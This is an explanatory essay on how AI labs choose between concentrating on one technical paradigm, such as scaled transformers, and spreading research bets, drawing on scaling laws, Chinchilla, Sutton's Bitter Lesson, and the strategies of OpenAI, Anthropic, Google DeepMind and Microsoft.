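# Betting on one technical paradigm or spreading research bets in pursuit of AGI

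## What a paradigm bet is and how labs place one

An organisation that wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a fixed amount of computing power, perhaps a few hundred researchers, and far more ideas than it can test. It must choose between one large project and several smaller ones. A single large project may pursue the wrong idea. Splitting resources may leave each project too small to show whether its idea works, and a rival that concentrates on one may build AGI first. Decision theorists call this a trade-off between exploration (trying uncertain alternatives) and exploitation (improving what already works).

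In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had a research staff of about 500 people and a spreadsheet of about 300 projects. Every month or two, he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, review and rank the projects. Chen said the hardest part is deciding which ones the company cannot fund for now.

Most of those 300 are small bets. A paradigm bet is a decision to commit a large share of an organisation's resources to one technical approach before anybody knows whether it will work.

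### The basic terms

AGI usually means an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, so that the same system could draft a contract and debug a program. Definitions differ, and whether anyone has built AGI yet depends on which one is used. OpenAI's definition is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When the company released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", according to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, David Luan, who ran engineering at OpenAI and later co-led the Google Brain lab, defined AGI more narrowly, as a model that can do anything a human can do on a computer. Because that definition covers only computer work, a lab that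 adopts it has less reason to spend money on robots.

A paradigm is the set of core methods, tools and standards of success that many research projects share. The word comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which uses it more strictly. In Kuhn's account, a mature science normally works under one paradigm at a time. Scientists give it up only after a crisis, and its successor brings standards that do not translate neatly into the old ones. AI researchers use the word for much smaller things, and labs budget according to this looser sense. Several paradigms coexist, and researchers compare them on the same tests and use parts of one in another. Chen, in Latent Space's *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), applied the word to the two-stage training that OpenAI used before it taught its models to reason at length. An outsider might see that change as just one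 more training stage.

Symbolic AI and neural networks are rival approaches to AI that date back to the 1950s. Symbolic AI uses explicit rules, logic and hand-written knowledge. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, used about 450 such rules to diagnose blood infections. A neural network consists of many simple connected units and learns the strengths of the connections from data. Given enough labelled photographs, it can learn to tell cats from dogs without hand-written rules.

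The transformer is a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer that works out which earlier words matter for the next one. After "the keys to the cabinet", attention lets the model give weight to "keys" and continue with "are". A large language model (LLM) is a very large neural network that first learns to predict text and then to follow instructions and do tasks. Nearly all LLMs are now transformers. Examples of LLMs include GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI and Claude from its competitor Anthropic.

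Pre-training is the first and broadest stage, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data. Astra's pre-training data included more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, according to the summary OpenAI published under the EU's AI Act. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. The model attempts something, and whatever earns a reward becomes more likely next time. RL works well for programming because code either passes a test or fails. Chen told Latent Space that it works badly for creative writing because two experts can disagree wildly about the same piece. Chen describes pre-training as giving a model knowledge of the world and RL as teaching it to reason with that knowledge.

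Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run models. Training Astra took more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of this work. Scaling means improving models mainly by using more compute, data and parameters (the adjustable connection strengths) while keeping the method largely the same. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had much the same design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many parameters. Labs use fitted curves called scaling laws to forecast part of the gain from such a step.

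### Three places to spread a bet

A portfolio is the set of approaches an organisation or field funds at the same time, together with the share of funding each receives. A bet can be spread within a single project, across a lab, or across the whole field, so people discussing portfolios can easily misunderstand each other.

Within a project, a team spends heavily on testing many designs and data mixtures at small scale before it commits to a final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which just under 10% paid for the final runs of released models. For two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares were about 12% (Z.ai) and 23% (MiniMax). These estimates are highly uncertain and cover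 only three companies, but they are consistent with Chen's remark to Core Memory that OpenAI puts more compute into exploration than into training the finished model.

The other 90% includes synthetic data, scaling experiments and models that the company never released, so it does not measure spending on rival paradigms. An experiment that makes a transformer slightly better counts as exploration in the accounts, but it is still a bet on transformers. Neither Chen nor Denain and Wu separate this kind of work from research on rival paradigms.

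Separate teams within a lab pursue different approaches. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists Gemini, the company's main family of models, alongside models for robots, music and video. It also lists RecurrentGemma, a small language model that replaces much of the transformer's attention with an older recurrent design. The list doesn't show how the lab divides its compute, so the side projects might get a fifth of it or a fiftieth.

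Different organisations in the field bet on different technical ideas. In 2025 Andrew Dai, then a researcher at Google, found that Gemini could not tell from photographs who was winning a board game. Dai wanted to work on the problem but concluded that the compute would not be available at Google, and left to found Elorian, a start-up for visual reasoning, Bloomberg reported in Advisor Perspectives (2026). Elorian is one of the neolabs, research-first start-ups that typically form around one technical idea. Because Google's lab concentrates on Gemini and Elorian on vision, the two together pursue a wider range of research than either does alone.

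Two fields can put the same total compute into each approach and still differ in how many approaches they test adequately. Suppose there are five approaches and five labs with 100 units of compute each. If every lab puts all its compute into a different approach, each approach gets 100 units. Each approach also gets 100 units if every lab splits its compute evenly, but then no lab spends more than 20 on any of them. If an approach shows what it can do only after a single lab spends 60 units on it, the focused labs test all five approaches and the labs that split their compute test none.

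If the threshold is 10 units, splitting looks much better, because every lab sees first-hand results on all five approaches and can move its compute to the one that works. If each lab instead focuses on a different approach and only one works, the other four labs have put everything into a failure. That may be fine for the field, but it is terrible for those four labs. The best strategy for the field can therefore differ from the best strategy for a lab, and much of the disagreement about paradigm bets is about how large the threshold is.

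A worse arrangement is also possible with the same numbers. If every lab puts 80 units into the same favourite and 20 into something of its own, each can truthfully say that it explores, but 400 of the field's 500 units go to one idea.

How diverse a lab looks also depends on how finely one divides approaches. OpenAI has groups for pre-training, for RL, and for alignment and post-training (the later training that shapes how a model behaves). Chen told Latent Space that each group ties perhaps three to five bets into the main research plan. Someone who works there might therefore count roughly nine to fifteen bets, but someone who doubts that language models can lead to AGI at all may well count them as a single bet on language models.

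### Who decides

Labs settle these questions in two ways. Either leaders set a direction and assign people and compute to it, or researchers propose projects and the lab allocates resources based on early results.

Before 2023, Google Brain was about as researcher-led as a corporate lab can be. It gave researchers credits to buy time on chips, at prices that changed with demand. According to Advisor Perspectives, colleagues pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. This worked for projects that a few friends could run together, but Luan told Latent Space that a giant training run required persuading 19 or 20 colleagues to stop working.

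OpenAI under Luan and others instead chose a small number of large scientific outcomes and pursued them whether or not the methods were novel, while leaving some room for bottom-up research. Luan compared a research leader to "a portfolio allocator", who gathers people around a few good ideas, moves resources towards whatever starts to work and disbands the other groups. Luan thinks Google would have won easily if it had given half its chips to Noam Shazeer, a Google researcher who was already talking about trillion-parameter models in 2017.

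Luan was on the winning side, which is a reason to discount this account a little. Luan also recalls waking up anxious every day while GPT-3 was growing, because Google had the chips and the inventors and looked likely to finish first. Luan saw the weakness of the credit market only later, from inside Google. The transformer also came out of Google, during a period when, as Luan describes it, you and your three best friends could write a paper that changed the world. Researcher-led allocation seems to have worked well for producing the idea, but it was poor at providing the resources to scale it up.

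Few large labs now use either method alone. In 2023, Google merged Brain with DeepMind, which had a more top-down structure. The merged lab still reserves some compute for individuals, but less when a large model is in training. At OpenAI, Chen gives large blocks of compute to the main bets and adds flexible pools that managers can use as they like. Leaders started the company's work on reasoning models despite resistance from colleagues who asked why they should do something else when they had a machine that worked. Chen said other parts of the plan started with a single researcher who brought evidence.

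How much freedom that leaves is disputed. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a person familiar with OpenAI's research said that original blue-sky work there is "quite tough" and that life outside the central teams is increasingly political. Chen rejected the description and pointed to hundreds of bottom-up projects. Both could be right, since a lab can have hundreds of small projects and still give too few resources to any that need to become large.

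### What a lab commits

Compute is the most visible stake. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on it in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Compute is also among the easier stakes to recover, because a lab can move the same chips to a different project the next month.

That flexibility has limits, because designers shape models to particular chips. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel explains that the Chinese lab DeepSeek designed its model's internals around one generation of Nvidia processors, and that the model runs poorly on Google's own chips. A lab that orders hardware years ahead is therefore partly betting on the kind of model it will want to run.

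Data is harder to redirect. When Luan founded Adept, a start-up building AI that operates office software, the usual photo collections didn't help much. The company had to assemble charts, invoices, receipts and screenshots, which took a lot of its time.

A paradigm bet also shapes a lab's staff. People who spend years on one method become good at it, and those who believe in another may leave. Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, left in 2024 to co-found ReflectionAI. He thought reinforcement learning was the next frontier and, as Advisor Perspectives reports, was not sure Google would pursue it. A lab that later switches methods has to hire such people back or train new ones.

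Reputation is the least tangible stake. Luan recalled that OpenAI needed a technical identity, since being a smaller Google Brain in a more convenient city would not attract anybody for long. A public technical identity helps a lab recruit and raise money, and it presumably makes abandoning the bet more embarrassing.

### Where things stand

The leading public models of late 2026 are built in broadly the same way. Labs pre-train a very large transformer, then improve it with RL and with further training that shapes its behaviour. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model to big bets on pre-training, RL and alignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same sequence of pre-training and then post-training, and discusses the model's RL environments. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from a generation before the current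 Gemini 4, specifies a mixture-of-experts transformer, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. According to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, every major open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 also uses this design. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose less about their designs, though the T in GPT stands for transformer. Labs still differ in details such as how many sub-networks they use at once.

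Such agreement could mean that the labs have found the best approach, or that they have watched one another closely and copied what sold. People who argue about paradigm bets take four main positions on what to do next:

- A lab should concentrate on the approach that is working, because more of the same is the likeliest source of the next large gain.
- A lab should run several approaches under one roof, so that it has a successor ready if the main one stalls.
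- Researchers who believe in a different approach, such as world models (which predict how an environment will change) or continual learning (in which a model goes on learning after its release), should found a lab for it, because an established lab will never give it enough.
- Whatever each lab does, funders and governments should keep the field as a whole diverse.

Someone can consistently want every lab to concentrate on one paradigm and the field to stay diverse, as long as the labs choose different paradigms. At present, the largest labs are concentrating on the same one.

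## The case for concentrating on one approach

People who want a lab to concentrate on one approach usually argue first that, over decades, methods that use more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that use more human insight. They then argue that a lab which already has such a method will gain more by putting more resources into it than by looking for another. The historical claim is better known, but it doesn't by itself justify choosing a single approach.

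### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation end up ahead "by a large margin". He attributed this to the falling price of compute. Most researchers work as if their compute were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But over slightly more than the length of a typical project, far more compute becomes available, and a general method can use it.

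Sutton cites four cases as evidence. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Search succeeded in Go 20 years later, in programs that also learned by playing themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes.

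For anyone setting a budget, Sutton's key point is that building human knowledge into systems competes with developing methods that make use of more computation: "Time spent on one is time not spent on the other." He grants that hand-built knowledge always helps at first, which is why it tempts people, but says it later plateaus and can even get in the way.

Sutton argues for a large class of methods, search and learning, so a lab that split its compute between five general learning methods would still be following his advice. The winning methods also relied on some human design. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still build in convolution, in which the same small filter slides across the whole image. The roboticist Rodney Brooks disputed Sutton's essay in *A Better Lesson* a week after it appeared. Sutton is now a prominent sceptic of large language models, which most people cite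 his essay to defend.

### The Big Blob of Compute

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes closer to arguing for one approach. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described an internal document from his time at OpenAI called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". The hypothesis was that clever new techniques matter very little and about seven things matter a lot: raw compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can "scale to the moon", and two technical conditions that keep the arithmetic stable as the model grows.

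The hypothesis always covered more than language. When Amodei wrote it, people were also working on robots, game-playing agents and reasoning as a separate problem. He now also applies it to RL. Companies have published results in which each doubling of training time adds roughly the same number of points to scores on mathematics contests. Amodei says Anthropic sees the same pattern across a wide variety of RL tasks.

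If Amodei is right, a second method given the same ingredients would do about as well as the first, so a lab that runs both only splits its compute between two smaller efforts. This reasoning connects Sutton's essay to the case for concentration, and it depends on the claim that technique hardly matters.

In the paper that introduced scaling laws for language models, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) found that performance depends strongly on scale and only weakly on the shape of the network, and concluded that "larger models will continue to perform better". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, later gave Patel the commercial reason for concentrating on scaling, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said companies love scaling because it is "a very low-risk way of investing your resources",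 whereas paying researchers to come up with something is much harder to plan. By then Sutskever had left to found Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a lab betting on a different approach, so he had no obvious reason to overstate the appeal of scaling.

### Anthropic's narrow focus

Anthropic has applied this thinking more strictly than most. *Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) describes the company as "hyper-focused on one big bet from the get-go", and the bet was scaling. Four of its seven co-founders had worked on the scaling-laws paper and left OpenAI within a year of publishing it.

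Anthropic then narrowed what it scaled. *Anthropic has moved away from chatbots to focus on complex tasks*, in The Decoder, reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's head of science, said it shifted its focus in late 2024 from chatbots to complex work such as research and programming. Programming suits RL because tests provide a clean reward, and it also suits Anthropic's business. Hobart reports that the heaviest enterprise users of Claude Code, its programming agent, spend about 20 times as much a month as enterprise customers who don't use it. Anthropic's revenue reached $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third.

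A lab that is confident in a method still has to decide how much compute to order and when it will need it. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Amodei explained that Anthropic was spending more cautiously than its larger rivals because even a slight miscalculation could ruin it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the company's share-sale prospectus, puts its compute commitments by October at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. A lab in that position could be right about scaling and still go bankrupt if its revenue arrives after its bills are due.

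### Predictable returns

Much of the confidence behind such sums goes back to one curve. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. It is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues trained many transformers, of very different sizes, and found that when the compute is well allocated the loss follows a power law:

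L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Increasing it a hundredfold cuts the loss by about 21%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute.

An 11% cut in loss is bigger than it sounds because loss is measured on a logarithmic scale. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing the next token from about 20 equally likely options. Cutting that loss by 11% reduces the number of options to about 14 or 15.

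The trend held across eight orders of magnitude of compute and for very different network shapes. Kaplan and colleagues found that varying the ratio of width to depth 40-fold changed the loss only slightly. A lab could therefore train small models, extrapolate the trend and forecast the loss of a larger model before paying to train it, whereas untried ideas have no established trend to extrapolate.

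The same formula also weakens the case for concentration. If a lab takes half the compute away from its main training run, the loss rises by a factor of 2^0.05, or about 3.5%. That looks like a small sacrifice for a second bet. Kaplan and colleagues noted that power laws mean diminishing returns, which normally favour spreading money across several bets. The curve makes the returns to compute reliable, but that alone doesn't require a lab to put all its compute into one approach.

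Competition is the usual reason given for concentrating on one approach. Halving the compute used to train a model raises its loss by 3.5%, which leaves a lab level with a rival that has half its compute. Sutskever told Patel that when everyone works within the same paradigm, compute becomes one of the big differentiators. This explains why a lab in a race would concentrate, but it's a weaker reason for anyone who only wants AGI to arrive and doesn't mind who builds it.

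### The recipe changed

The 2020 paper is now history, and its most practical advice turned out to be wrong. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that with ten times the compute a lab should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They fitted the loss as

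L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little training. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so on a fixed budget a larger model sees less data, and the best choice balances the two penalties.

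The researchers then tested the forecast. Their fits implied that the computing power DeepMind had used to train its model Gopher would be better used on a model about four times smaller, trained on about four times as much text. They built that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher and several other large models on a wide range of tests.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
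|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Part of the earlier error arose because Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the adjustments as training goes on) for every run, whatever its length. This made short runs look worse than they would have with proper tuning and skewed the estimated balance between model size and data. Many of their models were also very small.

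For about two years, several labs built models that were too big and undertrained, partly because they had all read the same paper. When a whole field concentrates on one approach, its labs share the same mistakes. But the correction came from people who were still working on transformers, and it made the original bet look better.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) later reconstructed part of Hoffmann and colleagues' data and challenged the precision they had reported for one of their fits. The best model size also depends on how much people will use the model. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted that a model smaller than the optimum makes sense once a lab counts the cost of running it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because the slope differs from one setting to another. The exponent of 0.05 comes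 from one dataset and one generation of transformers, so it is not a sound basis for forecasting the next GPT.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their scaling law would break down at or before about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. Chinchilla's training data passed a trillion tokens two years later. The estimate was based on a training recipe in which data grew slowly with compute, but data grows faster in Chinchilla's recipe.

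### What a lower loss is worth

Labs want lower loss because they hope it will make models more useful, but Kaplan and colleagues said they did not know how far it would improve performance on useful tasks. Benchmark scores can also be a poor guide to usefulness. Claude 4 did worse than Claude 3.7 on some popular coding benchmarks at release, yet Interconnects, in *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code*, judged it the better model in practice. In late 2025, Sutskever complained to Patel that models did brilliantly on hard tests while their economic impact was "dramatically behind".

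There are decent replies to this objection. Kaplan and colleagues found that as loss fell on the training text, it fell in parallel on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, so the models weren't just memorising the quirks of one source. Chinchilla's better allocation of compute also raised its score on a broad exam to 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher's. Small drops in loss can also matter more than they appear to, because even a perfect predictor would have some loss. If that minimum were 1.7, a model that went from 2.0 to 1.9 would have reduced its loss by only 5% but closed a third of the gap to the minimum.

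Sutskever's complaint is also out of date. Anthropic alone took in more than $28 billion in the two quarters ending in September 2026, much of it from customers who pay by use and can stop. This revenue shows that customers find the models useful, which had been in doubt, though it doesn't show that the models are close to AGI.

### Thresholds

In the example of five labs with 100 units of compute each, the outcome depended on how much compute an idea needs before researchers can tell how well it works. People who favour concentration think the amount is often large.

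Amodei's example is the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from a fairly narrow set of fiction and didn't generalise well to other text. GPT-2 learned from a broad scrape of web pages. Amodei recalled giving GPT-2 a list of house prices and floor areas and watching it continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression, although it had never seen that exact problem. A team that had stopped at GPT-1 could not have discovered this. But the comparison isn't a clean test of compute, because the training data also became broader.

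Hoffmann and colleagues noted that a lab can typically afford to train its largest models only once, so it cannot do a full-scale trial run first.

The case for large bets is hard to reconcile with the argument from predictable returns. If small runs forecast large ones, a lab can test a new idea at low cost and doesn't need to stake half its budget on it. Kaplan and colleagues suggested a way to hold both views. They noted that the economy grows smoothly overall, but no one can tell from the growth figures which technologies will appear. Similarly, loss may fall smoothly while particular abilities arrive suddenly. A lab can then forecast how well its next model will predict text and still be surprised by what the model can do.

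Sutskever accepts that thresholds exist and thinks they are now low for research. He told Patel that in the 1990s people had good ideas, but their computers were too small to demonstrate them convincingly. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, used two GPUs, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had validated it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed.

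Sutskever and Amodei each seem to be right about a different stage of research. A few dozen chips were enough to find the transformer, but not to show that it deserved most of a large lab's budget. Sutskever's lab had raised $3 billion, which is small by current standards, so it needs the compute thresholds for useful research to be low, while Amodei has several hundred billion dollars of compute on order.

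### Shared investment

Once a lab has built the tools for one method, its next project using that method costs less. The lab can reuse its software for spreading a model over thousands of chips and its pipelines for collecting and cleaning text, and its staff already know what tends to go wrong.

Concentrating on one approach can also save effort on tasks that nobody planned for. Anthropic built Claude Code for programmers, but Fortune (2026) found people using it to book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants. Amodei says the company's RL environments have the same purpose as GPT-2's broad pre-training data. The company aims to gather enough varied tasks that the model generalises to ones it hasn't practised.

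Code has a further advantage because AI research consists largely of writing it. Anthropic's own engineers are among the most important users of its tools. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If that works, each improvement to the main model makes the next one easier, and a side project that doesn't contribute to the loop is harder to justify because it competes with compounding gains.

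Spreading research bets leaves less compute for each one, even at rich labs. Patel told Sutskever that OpenAI spent more each year on experiments than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that big labs divide their compute among many work streams and kinds of media, "so it becomes fragmented", and that what remains for any one research idea is much closer to what SSI has. His argument supports concentration, though he wants to concentrate on a different approach from the big labs.

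The problem with this argument is that it would favour whichever method was adopted first, good or bad. Critics call one version of this the hardware lottery, in which an idea succeeds because it happens to suit existing chips. Defenders can say that much of the investment would carry over to another method, since a data centre full of GPUs can train most kinds of large neural network. But then switching would cost less than the argument implies, and so would funding a second approach alongside the first.

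### Methods off the curve

A scaling curve for transformers contains no information about a method that nobody has plotted. It might sit lower, or fall faster.

Researchers can sometimes plot how a rival design compares with transformers. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, on the same data as transformers. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage equally well but fell behind on later ones, where a model has more context to use. The comparison was cheap to run and identified a real weakness. Someone with a new language model design can do the same, so a lab that concentrates on transformers loses little by waiting for them to produce such a graph.

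Two methods can be compared on the same measure when they have the same goal. But a system that learns to act in an environment, or keeps learning after release, isn't mainly meant to predict the next word of a fixed text, so there may be no common measure for comparing it with one that is. The critics have a much stronger point about these systems.

Patel pressed Amodei on this by paraphrasing Sutton's view. A system with the true core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars of data and specially built environments to learn Excel, so perhaps the labs are "scaling the wrong thing". Amodei agreed that there is a puzzle, since models need trillions of tokens and no human hears trillions of words. He guessed that it probably doesn't matter, because pre-training does some of what evolution did for humans, and a trained model learns quickly from whatever it is shown. He also said he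 didn't know the full answer.

Economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that compute plus general methods "keeps winning", but asks for which problems, and what to do when current methods reach diminishing returns. Sutton's essay can't settle that because its examples are games, speech and vision, where researchers could easily score progress. Amodei is least sure about tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, although he expects AI to manage these too.

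### The bets that failed

Any list of successful concentrated bets leaves out the forgotten failures. Sutton gives four fields in which scaled-up general methods won, and none in which they failed. Radical Ventures, an investor in several neolabs, calls OpenAI and Anthropic "existence proofs" that a new team can reach the frontier, but in the same article expects most neolabs never to do so. These two examples show that a concentrated bet can succeed, but not how often. OpenAI also committed fully to transformers only after a few years of broader exploration, so its success is partly evidence for exploring before committing.

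The better reply is that some of the predictions came before the results. Hoffmann and colleagues used small runs to choose Chinchilla's size, then trained it. Amodei's document came before the scaling laws, though its exact date is a little unclear. He places it in 2017 but remembers GPT-1, which OpenAI published in 2018, as having just come out. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, accepts that he hasn't rewritten the hypothesis in hindsight, but notes that his past predictions about coding were too aggressive.

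Amodei now puts the chance of getting "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. When he first saw the scaling results in 2019, he put it at about 50%, which was far higher than most people would have said. A 50% chance can be an excellent bet when the prize is that large and few others are competing for it. But by his estimate, a lab that staked everything on scaling in 2019 was about as likely to fail as to succeed.

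## The case for running several approaches inside one lab

A lab might run several approaches because any one of them could fail, or because it expects AGI to need ingredients from more than one. People who favour diversifying often give both reasons, but the two reasons lead to different budgets.

### Google DeepMind's half-and-half policy

In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief executive at the time, described the lab's policy as "50% of our efforts on scaling, 50% of it is on innovation", betting that AGI would take both. He was speaking to the mathematician Hannah Fry on the lab's own podcast, transcribed in StationLM's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis* (2025).

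Fry asked Hassabis how Google's new Gemini 3 could lead so many benchmarks when people had expected scaling to hit a wall. Hassabis said he had seen diminishing returns but no wall. New models no longer doubled their predecessors' scores on every test, as perhaps happened three or four years earlier, but he said the gains still justified the investment. If he is right, labs should keep scaling but also look harder at the alternatives, because the next billion dollars spent on scaling will bring less improvement than the last billion did.

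Hassabis also thinks Google is unusually good at the innovation half. Google or DeepMind produced the transformer and AlphaGo, and he told Fry he likes it when the terrain gets harder, because then engineering alone isn't enough. In April 2026, he said on 20VC's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026) that he expects labs that can invent new algorithms to gain a bigger advantage over the next few years, according to Versolexis's transcript. This is a convenient view for the head of a lab with a very large research staff. OpenAI built its business on the transformer, which Google had invented and published, so a lab can also do well by waiting for other people's ideas.

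In January 2026 Hassabis told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that he thought AGI probably needed one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. He was sure that large foundation models (models like Gemini, which learn from broad data and can do many tasks) would be a key component of AGI, but unsure whether they would be all of it. He said Google's research staff let it pursue both scaling and entirely new ideas "with maximum force".

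No lab can literally do that, since a chip that is training Gemini can't test a new architecture at the same time. It's also unclear whether the halves Hassabis described refer to researchers, compute, or just his sense of where the attention goes. A lab could assign half its researchers to new ideas and still give nine-tenths of its chips to its main model. The halves also overlap, since Hassabis told Kantrowitz that scaling up "also involves innovation", and an improvement to pre-training could count towards either.

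Google DeepMind lists separate models for robots, music and video, along with Genie, which generates interactive worlds, and SIMA, an agent that plays in virtual worlds. But Google built the current versions of SIMA and its robot models on Gemini, and Hassabis told Kantrowitz that the plan is for the separate kinds of model to converge into one.

Much of the exploration also happens within Gemini. In June 2026 Oriol Vinyals, then one of its technical leads, discussed world models, agents and memory as next directions for research in Z Finance's *对话Gemini负责人* (2026), an interview published in Chinese. He thought memory might be the next paradigm after reasoning. He preferred giving a model something like a personal filing system over training separate weights for each user. A lab can test both designs without putting Gemini at risk, and Hassabis would presumably count such tests as innovation.

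### Who runs the lab now

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations from him. 机器之心's *谷歌AI重组* (2026), a Chinese account of Financial Times reporting, reports that Hassabis concentrates on long-term research and Kavukcuoglu on Gemini. Google's announcement, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which contains messages to staff from Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gives Kavukcuoglu a broader role. It puts him in charge of both Gemini and frontier research, with Hassabis advising.

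The change may be smaller than it looks, since Kavukcuoglu had already been running the lab day to day, as Peers wrote in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*. But it came when the lab was under pressure to concentrate its research. Google's next flagship model was months behind its June target, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had spent months urging the core AI staff to commit fully to Gemini, according to Reuters reporting relayed by 凤凰网科技's *外媒曝谷歌AI重组内幕* (2026). The same article reports that under Hassabis the lab had run more research projects than its competitors.

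In a late November interview covered by 财联社's *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026), Kavukcuoglu said that the lab's strategy and priorities had not changed. He was talking about the departure of well-known researchers, though, not about how the lab divides its effort. He also said that AGI is still the lab's "north star", but his remarks don't commit him to keeping the half-and-half split. The split is therefore best read as Hassabis's description of the lab in his last year as chief executive.

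### Microsoft's operating systems

Technology companies faced this choice long before there were AI labs. In the 1980s Microsoft's main product was MS-DOS, an operating system that users controlled by typing commands. By 1989 it had just under 90% of its market. Bill Gates nevertheless suspected that DOS was approaching its end, and MatthewBall.co's *Parallel Bets, Microsoft, and AI Strategies* describes how the company backed several possible successors while it went on developing DOS:

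- Windows, its own graphical system and its preferred winner
- OS/2, a system that it developed jointly with IBM and that IBM led
- Unix, through its own version, Xenix, and from 1989 a 20% stake in the largest seller of Unix for PCs
- applications such as Office, which could run on operating systems Microsoft didn't own

After Windows 3.0 became a great success in 1990, Microsoft quickly narrowed its bets. Its partnership with IBM broke down, and IBM took sole ownership of OS/2 in 1992. The essay suggests that Microsoft had probably learned a lot from the projects that lost, including why other teams had made certain design choices.

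Microsoft did much worse in mobile phones, where it tested fewer hypotheses. It assumed that a smartphone should be cheap, have a keyboard and suit business users, and that Microsoft should license software to manufacturers as it had for PCs. Those assumptions failed at about the same time, after the iPhone and then Android came out.

This precedent only partly applies to AI labs. Microsoft could sell each operating system and see within a few years whether customers wanted it. Apple was already selling computers with graphical displays, so Microsoft knew they could be built. An AI lab that funds a new kind of learning system may wait much longer to find out whether it works, and it may never work.

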